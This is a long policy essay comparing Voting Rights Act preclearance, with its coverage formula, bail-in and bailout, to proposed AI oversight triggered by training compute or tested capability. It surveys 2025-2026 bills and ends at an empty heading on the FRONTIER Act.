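# Should Oversight of Advanced AI Be Triggered by Track Record or by Capability Thresholds?

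## What preclearance is, and the two ways to trigger it

Preclearance is a requirement to get official approval before an action takes effect. The best-known American example comes from voting law. In 1970 a county in Mississippi could not lawfully move a polling place until the Attorney General or the federal trial court for the District of Columbia had cleared the move, while a county in Ohio could do so without federal approval. The rule applied to nearly every change in how a covered county ran its elections, and the Attorney General had 60 days to review each one (Garrett, *The Voting Rights Act*, 2023).

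Proposals now before Congress would put AI companies in the Mississippi county's position. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in December 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with a third bill, the FRONTIER Act. None of the three is law.

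The county had to ask for approval because of how Mississippi had run its elections. The state had made voters pass a test, and fewer than half of its adults had registered or voted in the 1964 presidential election. A developer would usually have to ask because of the size of what it builds, even if it had never harmed anybody. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, for instance, would require government testing before release for any developer whose systems cross a set threshold of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

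### Review before the act, liability after it

Most conduct needs no permission. A driver sets off when he likes, and if he hits someone, a court decides afterwards what he owes. This kind of law leaves people free to act and relies on the prospect of liability to make them careful. The Voting Rights Act combines this approach with review in advance. Section 2 bans racial discrimination in voting nationwide, and anyone who thinks an official has broken it must sue after the fact. Section 5 required advance review of voting changes, called preclearance, but only in some places. One reason to confine preclearance is that everyone it covers has to file and wait, including the many whose changes are harmless.

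Congress accepted that drawback in 1965 largely because lawsuits had been too slow. The Civil Rights Acts of 1957, 1960 and 1964 had all relied on lawsuits to protect voters. The House Judiciary Committee, in a report that Garrett quotes, complained that relief took years rather than months and barring one device often brought "no change in result, only in methods." The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights estimated that 6.7% of non-white Mississippians of voting age were on the rolls before the Act and 59.8% a couple of years after it. Preclearance does not explain the whole rise, since the Act also banned literacy tests in the covered states and allowed federal examiners to register voters. But the 6.7% is a fair indication of how little the earlier lawsuits had achieved.

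Courts also cannot undo some harms. The winner of an election held under a discriminatory rule takes office and votes on laws, and a judgment two years later cannot take those votes back. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, makes a similar point about AI. It says that without safeguards, powerful systems could cause severe and sometimes "potentially irreversible harms," though it adds that experts disagree on how probable this is. How well the argument applies depends partly on how a developer releases a model. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, though this doesn't undo what users have already done with it. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

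Preclearance also requires the party that has the relevant facts to disclose them. County officials knew why they wanted to move the polling place, while voters usually had to guess. AI developers likewise know what their own tests found, but Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry, including safety practices and testing before release. In an ordinary lawsuit, the plaintiff has to obtain such facts after the harm is done. Under preclearance, the applicant has to supply them to get an answer, and in the District of Columbia court the county carried the burden of proof.

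Review in advance is not always the better choice. Reviewers can withhold permission for bad reasons, and an understaffed office can delay harmless products for months. Legislators can also combine the approaches. The SAFE AI Act would pair testing before release with liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties, and add an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

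A mandatory review before release amounts to inspection rather than preclearance if the reviewer cannot block the release. For example, OpenAI has proposed compulsory evaluation of new models by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could ship its model if CAISI missed the deadline.

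Current federal practice is closer to the reverse. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, led to a voluntary review framework, and one clause of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* contrasts that clause with what followed. On June 12, 2026, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove two models from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, and it reportedly received approval for the broad launch in July. A company waiting for federal approval is in much the same position as the county in 1970, except that the county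 had published rules to consult.

### The five parts of a preclearance system

Those rules have five parts, and a legislature can get any one of them right while botching another.

The *trigger* is the rule that decides who or what must go through preclearance. The Voting Rights Act put its trigger, the coverage formula, in Section 4(b) and the duty to seek approval in Section 5. When the Supreme Court struck down the formula in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), Section 5 remained law but applied to almost no jurisdictions.

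The next part is the *filing*, which covers which acts require an application, what it must contain, who reviews it and what happens if nobody answers. A county had to file before changing its voting rules. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to file before a public release, and the SAFE AI Act would require testing even before a company used a model internally. The rule on silence deserves more attention than it gets. A county could proceed if the Attorney General raised no objection within 60 days. That default protects applicants from a slow office, whereas treating silence as a denial would protect the public when the office is too small to keep up.

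An application also needs a *standard of review*, meaning what the applicant has to show. The county had to show that its change had neither the purpose nor the effect of abridging the right to vote because of race. The test is demanding, but a lawyer can apply it to a polling place. Standards for AI models are much less settled. The SAFE AI Act would have the government set safety standards that models must meet, while Hashim and colleagues note that the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

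The *exit* is the way out of coverage. Under the Voting Rights Act, a jurisdiction with a sustained clean record could petition the District of Columbia court for release, a procedure known as bailout. Exits are harder to picture for AI. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained, or started to train, a model above a certain size, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That definition does not depend on how well the developer has behaved since.

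The last element is the *rule for updating the trigger*. Only Congress could change the voting formula. In the 1970s it added data from the 1968 and 1972 elections, and in 2006 it renewed the formula without newer data. A legislature can instead let an agency revise the threshold. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues recommend a mechanism that can change what is measured as well as the threshold's value.

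### Record triggers and capacity triggers

A *record trigger* covers a party because of its past conduct. A *capacity trigger* covers a party or product because of its measurable power or size. Road law has both. A driver may have to fit a breath-test lock to his car because he has a drunk-driving conviction. A truck driver needs a special license because of the truck's weight, however carefully he has driven.

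A record trigger can cover many jurisdictions at once or one at a time. The Voting Rights Act's coverage formula selected jurisdictions using statistics and their use of voting tests. Under the Act's other trigger, called bail-in, a federal court can put a jurisdiction under preclearance because of violations proved against it. Either way, someone has to decide what conduct counts and how many past years to examine, a period known as the look-back window. The conduct need not be a disaster. The FRONTIER Act uses four tests to define the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, observes that three of the four require no harm. A legislature could build a record trigger on reports like these.

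Capacity triggers can rest on a company's revenue or its spending, but AI legislation leans most heavily on training compute.

### Training compute and tested capability

A large language model is a program whose behavior depends on a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. These numbers start out random, so the model's output is gibberish. To train the model, a computer runs a passage of text through it to get a prediction of each next word, measures how far off the predictions were, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The computer repeats this step an enormous number of times. After trillions of words, the model predicts well and has also gained abilities such as writing software. Developers then continue training it on narrower material, such as problems with checkable answers.

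All of this is arithmetic. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. (FLOPS, with a final capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed.) *Training compute* is the total number of these operations in the training of a model. For a model that uses every parameter at every step, engineers have a rule of thumb:

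training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four to work out the corrections. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The FRONTIER Act would set its threshold at that number and would also count any later substantial modification of the model. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach the threshold.

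Compute is used as a proxy for capability because larger training runs have fairly reliably produced more capable models. More parameters and more text reduce prediction error, and models with lower error tend to have a wider range of skills. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that no other single measure is as suitable for identifying the models that deserve scrutiny. They write that compute correlates with capability and risk, and that outsiders can verify it. A regulator can also get the figure early, because a developer has to arrange its chips before training and can estimate the total before there is a model to examine.

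Heim and Koessler also call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. The rule of thumb shows why, since it gives the same product whether the training text was excellent or poor and whether the developer's methods were efficient or wasteful. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold as a first filter but not rely on it alone to decide what precautions a model needs.

The alternative is to test what a model can do. Evaluators might, for example, give it a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. Executive Order 14409 takes this approach. According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the order directs the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes subject to review. Strictly, a *capability threshold* is a level of tested ability like this one, though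 people often use the phrase for compute lines too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that OpenAI has called its own capability thresholds "risk thresholds," a term the paper reserves for limits on risk itself.

Testing gets closer to what regulators care about, but it requires a model to test, and its results are only as good as the tasks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore proposes using compute to decide which models get a closer look, and capability and risk to help decide whether a high-stakes step such as a release may go ahead. A rule based on tested capability is still a capacity trigger, because it depends on what the model can do, not on what its developer has done.

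### What makes a trigger good

A trigger determines who must ask permission before acting, and it can err in two ways. It may miss a party whose next act will do serious harm, or it may impose paperwork and delay on a party whose acts are harmless. Moving a numerical threshold reduces one error but increases the other. For example, lowering a compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations would cover more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones. A measure that tracks danger more closely can reduce both errors, so what to measure deserves as much debate as where to set the threshold.

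People also respond to a trigger once they know where it lies. Before 1965, officials replaced one barred voting device with another, and a developer just under a compute threshold has reason to stay there. Keeping the rule secret makes it harder to game, but then nobody can plan for it or easily check whether officials apply it evenly. The federal review framework for AI was still unpublished in October 2026, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

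A trigger has to hold up in court and stay current, and the two requirements are connected. The Supreme Court upheld the voting formula in 1966, when its data were two years old, and struck it down in 2013, when its newest data were four decades old. The obvious remedy is to revise the trigger often. A fixed number in a statute is easy to understand but ages quickly. An agency that can change the number at will can keep up with the technology, but each change gives companies that dislike it something new to sue over.

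## How the Voting Rights Act decided who needed permission

By 1965 the Supreme Court had spent half a century striking down devices that kept Black citizens from voting, and officials kept finding new ones. Beginning in 1890, seven Southern states had required voters to read and write. More than two-thirds of Black adults in each of those states were illiterate then, compared with less than a quarter of white adults. The states let illiterate whites vote anyway through exceptions such as the grandfather clause, which typically excused men whose ancestors had been able to vote. The Court struck down grandfather clauses in 1915, new procedural hurdles in 1939, the whites-only primary in 1944 and racial gerrymandering (drawing boundaries to weaken voters of one race) in 1960, according to *South Carolina v. Katzenbach*, its 1966 decision upholding the Voting Rights Act (edited text from Teaching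 American History).

By then officials relied mainly on the tests, which they gave unequally. In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach*, Chief Justice Warren (1966) described registrars who gave white applicants easy versions or excused them, and who failed Black applicants for the slightest error. Federal courts had found this kind of discrimination in all 26 Justice Department voting cases that reached final judgment in Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi. Winning those cases changed little. Preparing one could take 6,000 hours of work on registration records, and some local officials closed the registration office. In Dallas County, Alabama, where Selma is, the Justice Department litigated for four years and won two findings of widespread discrimination. In that time the number of registered Black voters rose from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black residents of voting age, according to the opinion's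 text at FindLaw.

Preclearance made officials wait for federal approval before changing voting rules, where voters had previously had to wait for courts to strike the rules down. Warren wrote that Congress could reasonably shift "the advantage of time and inertia" from the perpetrators to their victims. He justified this unusual power on the grounds that some of the covered states had contrived new rules solely to get around court decrees, and Congress had reason to think they would try the same with the Act. The original case for preclearance therefore rested on the officials' track record.

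### A formula fitted to known offenders

Congress did not name the offenders in the statute. It wrote a formula. As enacted in 1965, Section 4(b) covered a state, or a county taken as a separate unit, if both of these were true:

1. On November 1, 1964, it maintained a "test or device" for registering or voting.
2. Fewer than 50 percent of its voting-age residents had registered by that date, or fewer than 50 percent voted in the presidential election that month.

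A "test or device" meant any requirement that a voter read, write or interpret something, show some level of education or knowledge of a subject, have good moral character, or have registered voters or members of some other class vouch for him. The Attorney General decided whether a place had such a test, and the Director of the Census decided whether it fell below 50 percent. Their findings took effect when the government published them, and no court could review them.

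Congress added to the formula twice, according to the Department of Justice's *Section 4 Of The Voting Rights Act*. A place was covered if it met any one of the three versions.

| Enacted | Date of the test and voting figures | What counted as a test or device | Places covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | November 1964 | The four requirements above | All of Alabama, Alaska, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and Virginia; counties in Arizona, Hawaii, Idaho and North Carolina |
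| 1970 | November 1968 | The same four | Parts of ten states, including California, Connecticut, Maine, Massachusetts and New York |
| 1975 | November 1972 | The same four, plus English-only election materials where a single language minority made up more than 5 percent of voting-age citizens | All of Alaska, Arizona and Texas; parts of California, Florida, Michigan, New York, North Carolina and South Dakota |

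The formula covered nine whole states and parts of six others when the Supreme Court struck it down in *Shelby County* (Whitaker 2019, *History and Enforcement of the Voting Rights Act of 1965*).

South Carolina told the Court in 1966 that the formula was awkwardly designed and ignored local conditions that had nothing to do with race. Warren answered that Congress had started with particular places, most of which "were familiar to Congress by name." Federal courts had repeatedly found discrimination in Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi, and the Justice Department and the Civil Rights Commission had more fragmentary evidence for Georgia, South Carolina and much of North Carolina. All of these places used voting tests and had 1964 turnout at least 12 points below the national average, so Congress built the formula from those two features. The formula also covered a few other places, and Warren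 held that Congress could infer a danger of discrimination there too, at least until they showed that their recent record was clean.

The formula therefore had the purpose of a record trigger, since Congress wanted to reach governments that had discriminated, but it worked much like a capacity trigger. Neither element required proof of discrimination. The Court had held a few years earlier that a literacy test was not unconstitutional in itself, and turnout can be low for many reasons. Two officials checked two measurable facts and published the result without a hearing, which made coverage fast. Seven states came under coverage on August 7, 1965, the day after President Johnson signed the Act, whereas the lawyers in Selma had needed four years to add 227 names to the rolls of one county.

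This led to errors in both directions. The formula covered Alaska, three counties in Arizona and one in Idaho, and within months all of them had asked a court to release them. Elmore County, Idaho, won its release in 1966 and, according to the Department of Justice's list, won release again in 1984, after Congress had added the 1968 figures. The 1970 version covered parts of ten states, and five of those states filed successful suits to have places released.

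The 1965 formula also missed places such as Texas and Arkansas, which had no literacy test in 1964. Warren thought such gaps irrelevant, because officials had mostly discriminated by misusing tests and Congress could deal with the main problem first. He added that the record showed no recent discrimination involving tests in any place the formula left out. Congress brought in Texas a decade later by widening the definition of a test to include English-only ballots. It could adjust the proxy this way only because it already had evidence of a different kind of discrimination.

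### One polling place under review

A proposed change in McComb, Mississippi, shows how the review worked. Clarke (2021), the head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, described it in testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Kristen Clarke*. Black residents on the east side of the city's railroad tracks had long voted near their homes, at the Martin Luther King Jr. Community Center. The city wanted to move their polling place to the American Legion Hut, on the west side. Many of them had no car and would have had to travel a long way to reach a safe crossing.

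McComb's first step was to file with the Justice Department. The department's regulations, in the eCFR's *Procedures for the Administration of Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act* (1987), called for copies of the old and new rules, the reasons for the change, its expected effect on minority voters, and a statement that it was not yet in force. For a polling place change, the department also asked for maps showing the old and new sites and where minority residents lived. Each week it notified anyone who had signed up to hear about submissions, and any resident could send comments, confidentially if they wished.

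If the department did not respond within 60 days of receiving a filing, its silence counted as approval. If the filing was incomplete, the department could request the missing information in writing, and a new 60-day period began when the information arrived. It could do this only once, so it could not delay a decision indefinitely through repeated requests.

Reviewers judged a change's effect by whether it would leave minority voters worse off than before. Under this retrogression standard, which the Supreme Court set in *Beer v. United States* (1976), they compared the new practice with the existing one without judging whether either was fair. McComb's plan failed because it would have made the trip to the polls harder. If the city had always had its only polling place west of the tracks, it would have had no change to submit, and preclearance would not have affected the arrangement, though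 voters could still have sued under Section 2.

The city also had to persuade the department that a change was harmless. If the evidence conflicted and the department could not tell, the regulations required it to object. In an ordinary lawsuit, the defendant wins when the evidence is evenly balanced.

The department objected, and McComb could not lawfully make the move. A jurisdiction in that position could ask the department to reconsider, drop the plan or submit a different one. It could also go to the federal trial court in Washington, with or without asking the department first. Three judges there would consider the change from scratch, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. South Carolina took the court route with a 2011 law requiring voters to show photo identification. During the trial, state officials adopted a looser reading of the law that accommodated voters with a reasonable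 obstacle to getting an ID, and the judges approved the law on condition that the state keep to that reading. Such trials were rare because going through the department was quicker and cheaper. The Department of Justice's *About Section 5 Of The Voting Rights Act* reports that well over 99 percent of changes went through the department.

Places covered by the Act needed permission even for changes that made voting easier. In 1965, South Carolina amended its law to keep polling places open until 7 p.m. instead of 6 p.m., without getting the change approved. The Attorney General said at the Supreme Court hearing that he did not object to the extra hour, but the state still needed permission for it.

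Justice Hugo Black agreed that Congress could choose the covered places by formula, suspend their literacy tests, and send in federal officials to register voters, but he dissented on preclearance. Making states "beg federal authorities to approve their policies" treated them, he wrote, as little better than "conquered provinces." He thought the federal government should wait until a state law was in force and then sue. People who object to preclearance for AI developers may likewise be objecting either to the trigger or to the approval requirement.

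### What the reviewers stopped

In the first decade of this century the department received 4,500 to 5,500 submissions a year, covering 14,000 to 20,000 changes. Over the life of the system it objected to about one percent of changes, making more than 3,000 objections by June 2013.

A critic can read that one percent as proof that the trigger was far too broad, since about 99 changes in 100 turned out to be acceptable. Clarke reads it as a sign that the law deterred officials from proposing discriminatory changes they knew would fail. Both could be true, and the objection rate alone cannot settle the question. The withdrawals provide a little more evidence, since jurisdictions altered or withdrew more than 800 proposed changes after 1982. Clarke also cites a study by Luis Ricardo Fraga and Maria Lizet Ocampo of Stanford, who found that between 1999 and 2005 the department's written requests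 for more information stopped more than six times as many changes as its formal objections did.

So the objections undercount the changes that the review stopped, though they may not undercount the changes it was right to stop. In May 2008 Alaska submitted a plan to merge several voting precincts and polling places, some of them serving many Alaska Native voters. In July the department asked for maps and for the state's reasons, and Alaska withdrew the mergers less than three weeks later. The state may have had no good answer, or it may have had one and decided that the mergers weren't worth the work of replying.

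A false alarm at least created little work. Clarke says that a town clerk could clear a plainly harmless change with a page or two of documentation and no lawyer, often before the 60 days were up. She was asking Congress to bring preclearance back, so she had reason to stress how easy it had been. But several states that had been covered by the system, including Mississippi, told the Supreme Court in *Shelby County* that the department had run it flexibly. A broad trigger is reasonable when a filing is two pages long, but if a filing requires weeks of testing on an AI model, the same share of false alarms creates far more work.

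### Bail-in: coverage by court order

Section 3(c) of the Act, the bail-in provision, is triggered by a jurisdiction's record itself, with no proxy. A federal court must find that a state or locality violated the Fourteenth or Fifteenth Amendment in a way that justifies "equitable relief," meaning a court order such as an injunction rather than money. (Congress added the Fourteenth Amendment to this provision in 1975.) The court then keeps the case open for as long as it thinks appropriate, and during that time the jurisdiction cannot change its voting rules without clearance from the court or the Attorney General. The plaintiffs must prove the original violation, but after that the jurisdiction most likely has to show that each new change is harmless.

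Herman, in *Reviving the Prophylactic VRA*, a 2023 article in the Yale Law Journal, counts 22 uses of the provision in about four decades. In most of them the jurisdiction agreed to preclearance as part of a settlement. New Mexico did so in 1984, accepting ten years of review for its legislative maps. Courts imposed it over opposition only six times:

- Gadsden County's school board, in Florida (1984)
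- Arkansas (1990)
- Evergreen, Alabama (2014)
- Pasadena, Texas (2017)
- Jefferson County's school board, in Alabama (2019)
- Florida (2022), though an appeals court put that order on hold within weeks

The court in the Arkansas case found that the state had repeatedly passed laws requiring a majority to win local elections after Black candidates had begun to win with less than half the vote. It therefore required Arkansas to get federal approval for any new majority-vote rule, but left the rest of the state's election law alone. The formula could not have produced this order, because it had never covered Arkansas and it applied to every change a covered place made to its election rules.

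Other states avoided coverage despite findings of discrimination against them. In 2016 a federal appeals court concluded that North Carolina's legislature had passed a package of voting restrictions in order to discriminate. The court blocked the package but declined to impose preclearance because it was "not necessary here in light of our injunction." That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the history that produced the Act, because an injunction blocks a law the legislature has already passed, while preclearance applies to the laws it passes next. The Justice Department requested bail-in for Texas in July 2013, a month after *Shelby County*, and a federal court refused in 2019, eight years after the lawsuit over the state's maps began. In August 2025 a three-judge court that had found intentional discrimination in Alabama's 2023 congressional map declined to require preclearance of the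 state's future maps.

Herman gives two reasons why courts rarely use the provision. Judges and lawyers have generally assumed that it requires proof of *intentional* racial discrimination, which is expensive to establish and easy for a careful legislature to hide. And when a court can decide a case under an ordinary statute, it usually doesn't rule on the Constitution, so it doesn't make the finding that would trigger bail-in. Herman argues that the text allows broader use. On his reading, a law that severely burdens everyone's right to vote could trigger bail-in without proof of racial motive, though courts had not considered this idea when he wrote. He also argues that a court could impose preclearance after merely declaring a law unconstitutional, even if an election is too soon for it to block the law.

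A trigger that requires a proven violation produces few false alarms, but it rarely takes effect. It also depends on lawsuits, and Congress adopted preclearance because such lawsuits were slow.

### Bailout: the way out

Congress knew that the formula would cover some innocent places, so it let them seek release through a process called bailout. Under the 1965 Act, a covered state or county had to convince the court in Washington that it had not used a test to discriminate in the past five years. South Carolina called this burden impossible, but Warren thought it quite bearable, since election officials could swear to their own conduct and then rebut whatever evidence the government produced. He also relied on bailout to defend the formula's overbreadth and the ban on court review of federal officials' findings, because a wrongly covered place could get out.

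In 1982 Congress made the test stricter, effective August 1984. An applicant now had to show a clean record for the previous ten years. It had to have submitted every voting change in advance and drawn no objections. It could not have lost a voting discrimination suit or settled one by abandoning a discriminatory practice, and it could not have such a suit pending. It also had to have made constructive efforts to widen access to voting. Every town and school district within its borders had to meet the same conditions, so one school board could keep a whole county covered. For ten years after release, the court could reopen the case if the jurisdiction engaged in disqualifying conduct.

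Few jurisdictions bailed out. The Department of Justice lists no successful bailout between August 1984 and October 1997, and every one from then until late 2009 was in Virginia. In a 2009 case, the Supreme Court noted that only 17 of the more than 12,000 covered jurisdictions had bailed out since 1982, and ruled that any unit that had to submit voting changes for approval could apply, even a local utility district. The department lists 24 more bailouts in less than four years after the ruling, including one that covered Merced County, California, and some 84 smaller governments inside it. No state ever bailed out under the 1982 test.

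The low numbers do not prove that the conditions were unreasonable, since a county that sent Washington a few short letters a year may have seen no point in paying lawyers to end the requirement. But the jump after 2009 suggests that at least some places had wanted to leave and could not apply. The 1982 test had some merit as a design because it rewarded the behavior the Act was meant to encourage. A county that filed everything and discriminated against nobody was building its case for release. The rule about subordinate governments weakened this incentive for states, which could not realistically guarantee every school board's compliance for ten years.

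### What coverage achieved

Mississippi's jump in registration after 1965 cannot show how much coverage contributed, because the Act did several things at once. North Carolina allows a better comparison between similar places, because the formula covered only some of its counties. Adriane Fresh, in *The Effect of the Voting Rights Act on Enfranchisement* (2018), compared changes in registration and turnout in the covered counties with changes in the others. She estimated that coverage raised Black registration by 14 to 19 percentage points, white registration by 10 to 13 points, and overall turnout by 10 to 19 points. These large effects reflect everything that came with coverage in 1965, not preclearance alone.

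Desmond Ang's *Do 40-Year-Old Facts Still Matter?* (2019) comes closer to isolating the effect of preclearance by studying the places that came under coverage with the 1975 amendments. By then Congress had banned literacy tests nationwide, so coverage mainly added preclearance, along with a duty to provide election materials in minority languages. Ang used the same kind of comparison, difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in turnout elsewhere from the change in newly covered places over the same period. He found that preclearance raised long-run turnout by 4 to 8 percentage points because of lasting gains among minority voters. The Democratic share of the vote also dropped sharply in the covered places, which Ang attributes to a backlash among racially conservative whites.

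The method's weak point is its assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel if Congress had done nothing. Congress chose the covered places partly because their turnout was low, and places with unusually low turnout tend to recover somewhat on their own. This problem affects Ang's estimates over decades less than it would a comparison of two elections, and they remain the best evidence that preclearance itself had a lasting effect.

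Events after preclearance ended show that it had been holding back particular laws. On the day of the *Shelby County* decision, Texas announced that it would enforce a photo ID law that had already failed review by both the department and the court in Washington. The next day, a North Carolina senator said that the legislature would now move ahead with a full election bill, and the proposal then grew from 16 pages to 57. An appeals court found the resulting law discriminatory in 2016, after some of its provisions had been in force for as long as three years.

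Studies of turnout after 2013 disagree. Mayya Komisarchik and Ariel White, in *Throwing Away the Umbrella*, compared formerly covered places with the rest of the country before and after the decision and found no drop in Black or Hispanic turnout. Kyle Raze's *Voting Rights and the Resilience of Black Turnout* (2022) found that the gap between Black and white turnout had not widened in the affected states. But *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout* (2024), by the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for voting rights, used nationwide voter files up to 2022 and found that the racial gap had grown almost twice as fast in formerly covered places as in comparable places elsewhere.

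Part of the disagreement may come from timing, since the Brennan Center's data cover more elections and states need time to pass new restrictions and put them into practice. The response to the laws may also contribute. Campaigns and civil rights groups can work harder to bring out voters who are angry about a new obstacle, and if they succeed, turnout holds steady even though voting has become harder. It is fair to say that the end of preclearance did not cause a quick collapse in minority turnout, but whether it caused a slower decline is still an open question.

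Turnout is also a poor measure of much of what the reviewers did. Many objections concerned who could win an election, which can change even if turnout doesn't. In 2011 the parish of East Feliciana, Louisiana, submitted a new map for its governing body. The parish's mapmaker had met privately with the four white members but not the Black members, and the plan cut the Black share of one district so much that Black voters there could no longer elect the candidate they wanted. The department objected, the parish drew a different map, and ten years later a Black member held the seat.

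## How training-compute thresholds work in AI law

Congress based the Voting Rights Act's 1965 coverage formula on facts that two officials could look up. Legislators who want to regulate powerful AI models have looked for a fact that is as easy to check, and most have chosen training compute. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²⁵ in Europe. This rule is harder to apply than to state, because somebody has to decide which operations count, and the people who know the total work for the developer.

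### What goes into the count

A developer can estimate its total from the size of the model and its training text, using the rule of thumb given earlier. It can also work from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × running time

Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and gets 35 percent of that speed on average. The chips perform 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. If the company rents the chips from a cloud provider, the provider knows most of these numbers, so a regulator could check the company's figure against the provider's records.

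It is harder to say when training ends. After the long training run on text, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and further training strengthens whatever produced the good ones. This can use a lot of compute. A developer that uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on text and 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning crosses a 10²⁶ threshold only if the law adds the two together. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, adds them and also counts any later fine-tuning (extra training on narrower material). The European Union's AI Act also counts the compute used to generate artificial training data. Neither counts the operations a finished model performs for its users.

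Suppose a startup downloads a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars. On a literal reading of the FRONTIER Act, the startup has trained a frontier model, because the compute total for its version includes the original run. The European Commission addressed this problem in its 2025 guidelines. Under them, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

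The FRONTIER Act's threshold applies only to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and design for many different tasks. It would not cover a huge model that only forecasts the weather.

### When the number is known, and who reports it

The first American rule of this kind was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. Licensing had respectable support at the time, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models. The order was milder, requiring companies that were developing such models, or intended to, to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations used in training, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

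President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered companies that intended to train a model above its compute threshold, so the duty to report could begin before training did. The order also required anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and computing power. The government could therefore have learned about the capacity for a large training run even if the developer did not report the run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule on regular reporting.

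The EU also relies on developers to come forward. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will. The model is then presumed to have "high-impact capabilities," though the developer can try to rebut this by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must comply but can later request a reassessment. The developer's argument has to be about the model, whereas a county seeking bailout had to show ten years of good behavior.

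The European Commission can also extend the rules to a model below the compute threshold after considering factors such as its capabilities and number of users.

American legislators have mostly left developers to determine for themselves whether they are covered. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to file an annual disclosure statement listing names, addresses, owners and contact people, but not compute. A company that miscalculated its compute and ignored its duties would risk fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, but the regulator would need some other reason to investigate. Under the Voting Rights Act, by contrast, the Census Director could work out whether a county was covered without asking the county.

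### The thresholds side by side

| Law or bill | Status | Compute line | Money test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵, rebuttable | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in revenue the previous year, for the fullest duties | Publish a report with each new model and report incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework |
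| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | 10²⁶ | As in California | Similar to California, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Part of a framework similar to California's | Revenue, for large developers | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced 2025 | 10²⁶ | None | Submit to government testing before release |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced 2026 | 10²⁶, including later training | Revenue and AI spending, in two tiers | Reports for all; audits and outside verification for the biggest |

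The American thresholds are ten times the European one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which puts it above the European threshold but well below the American ones.

The enacted laws in the table mostly require disclosure, and none requires preclearance. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy, with companies designing and disclosing their own safety practices and government bodies checking the claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

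A crude threshold is easier to accept when it triggers light duties. If California's law covers a harmless model, the developer has to write a report, which is a much smaller burden than losing a product launch. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses the same measure to trigger a much heavier duty. It would prohibit developers from releasing a covered model, even as open source, unless they took part in the Energy Department's testing program. Biometric Update reports a penalty of at least $1 million a day. It therefore matters much more under this bill whether 10²⁶ is the right number.

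### The FRONTIER Act in detail

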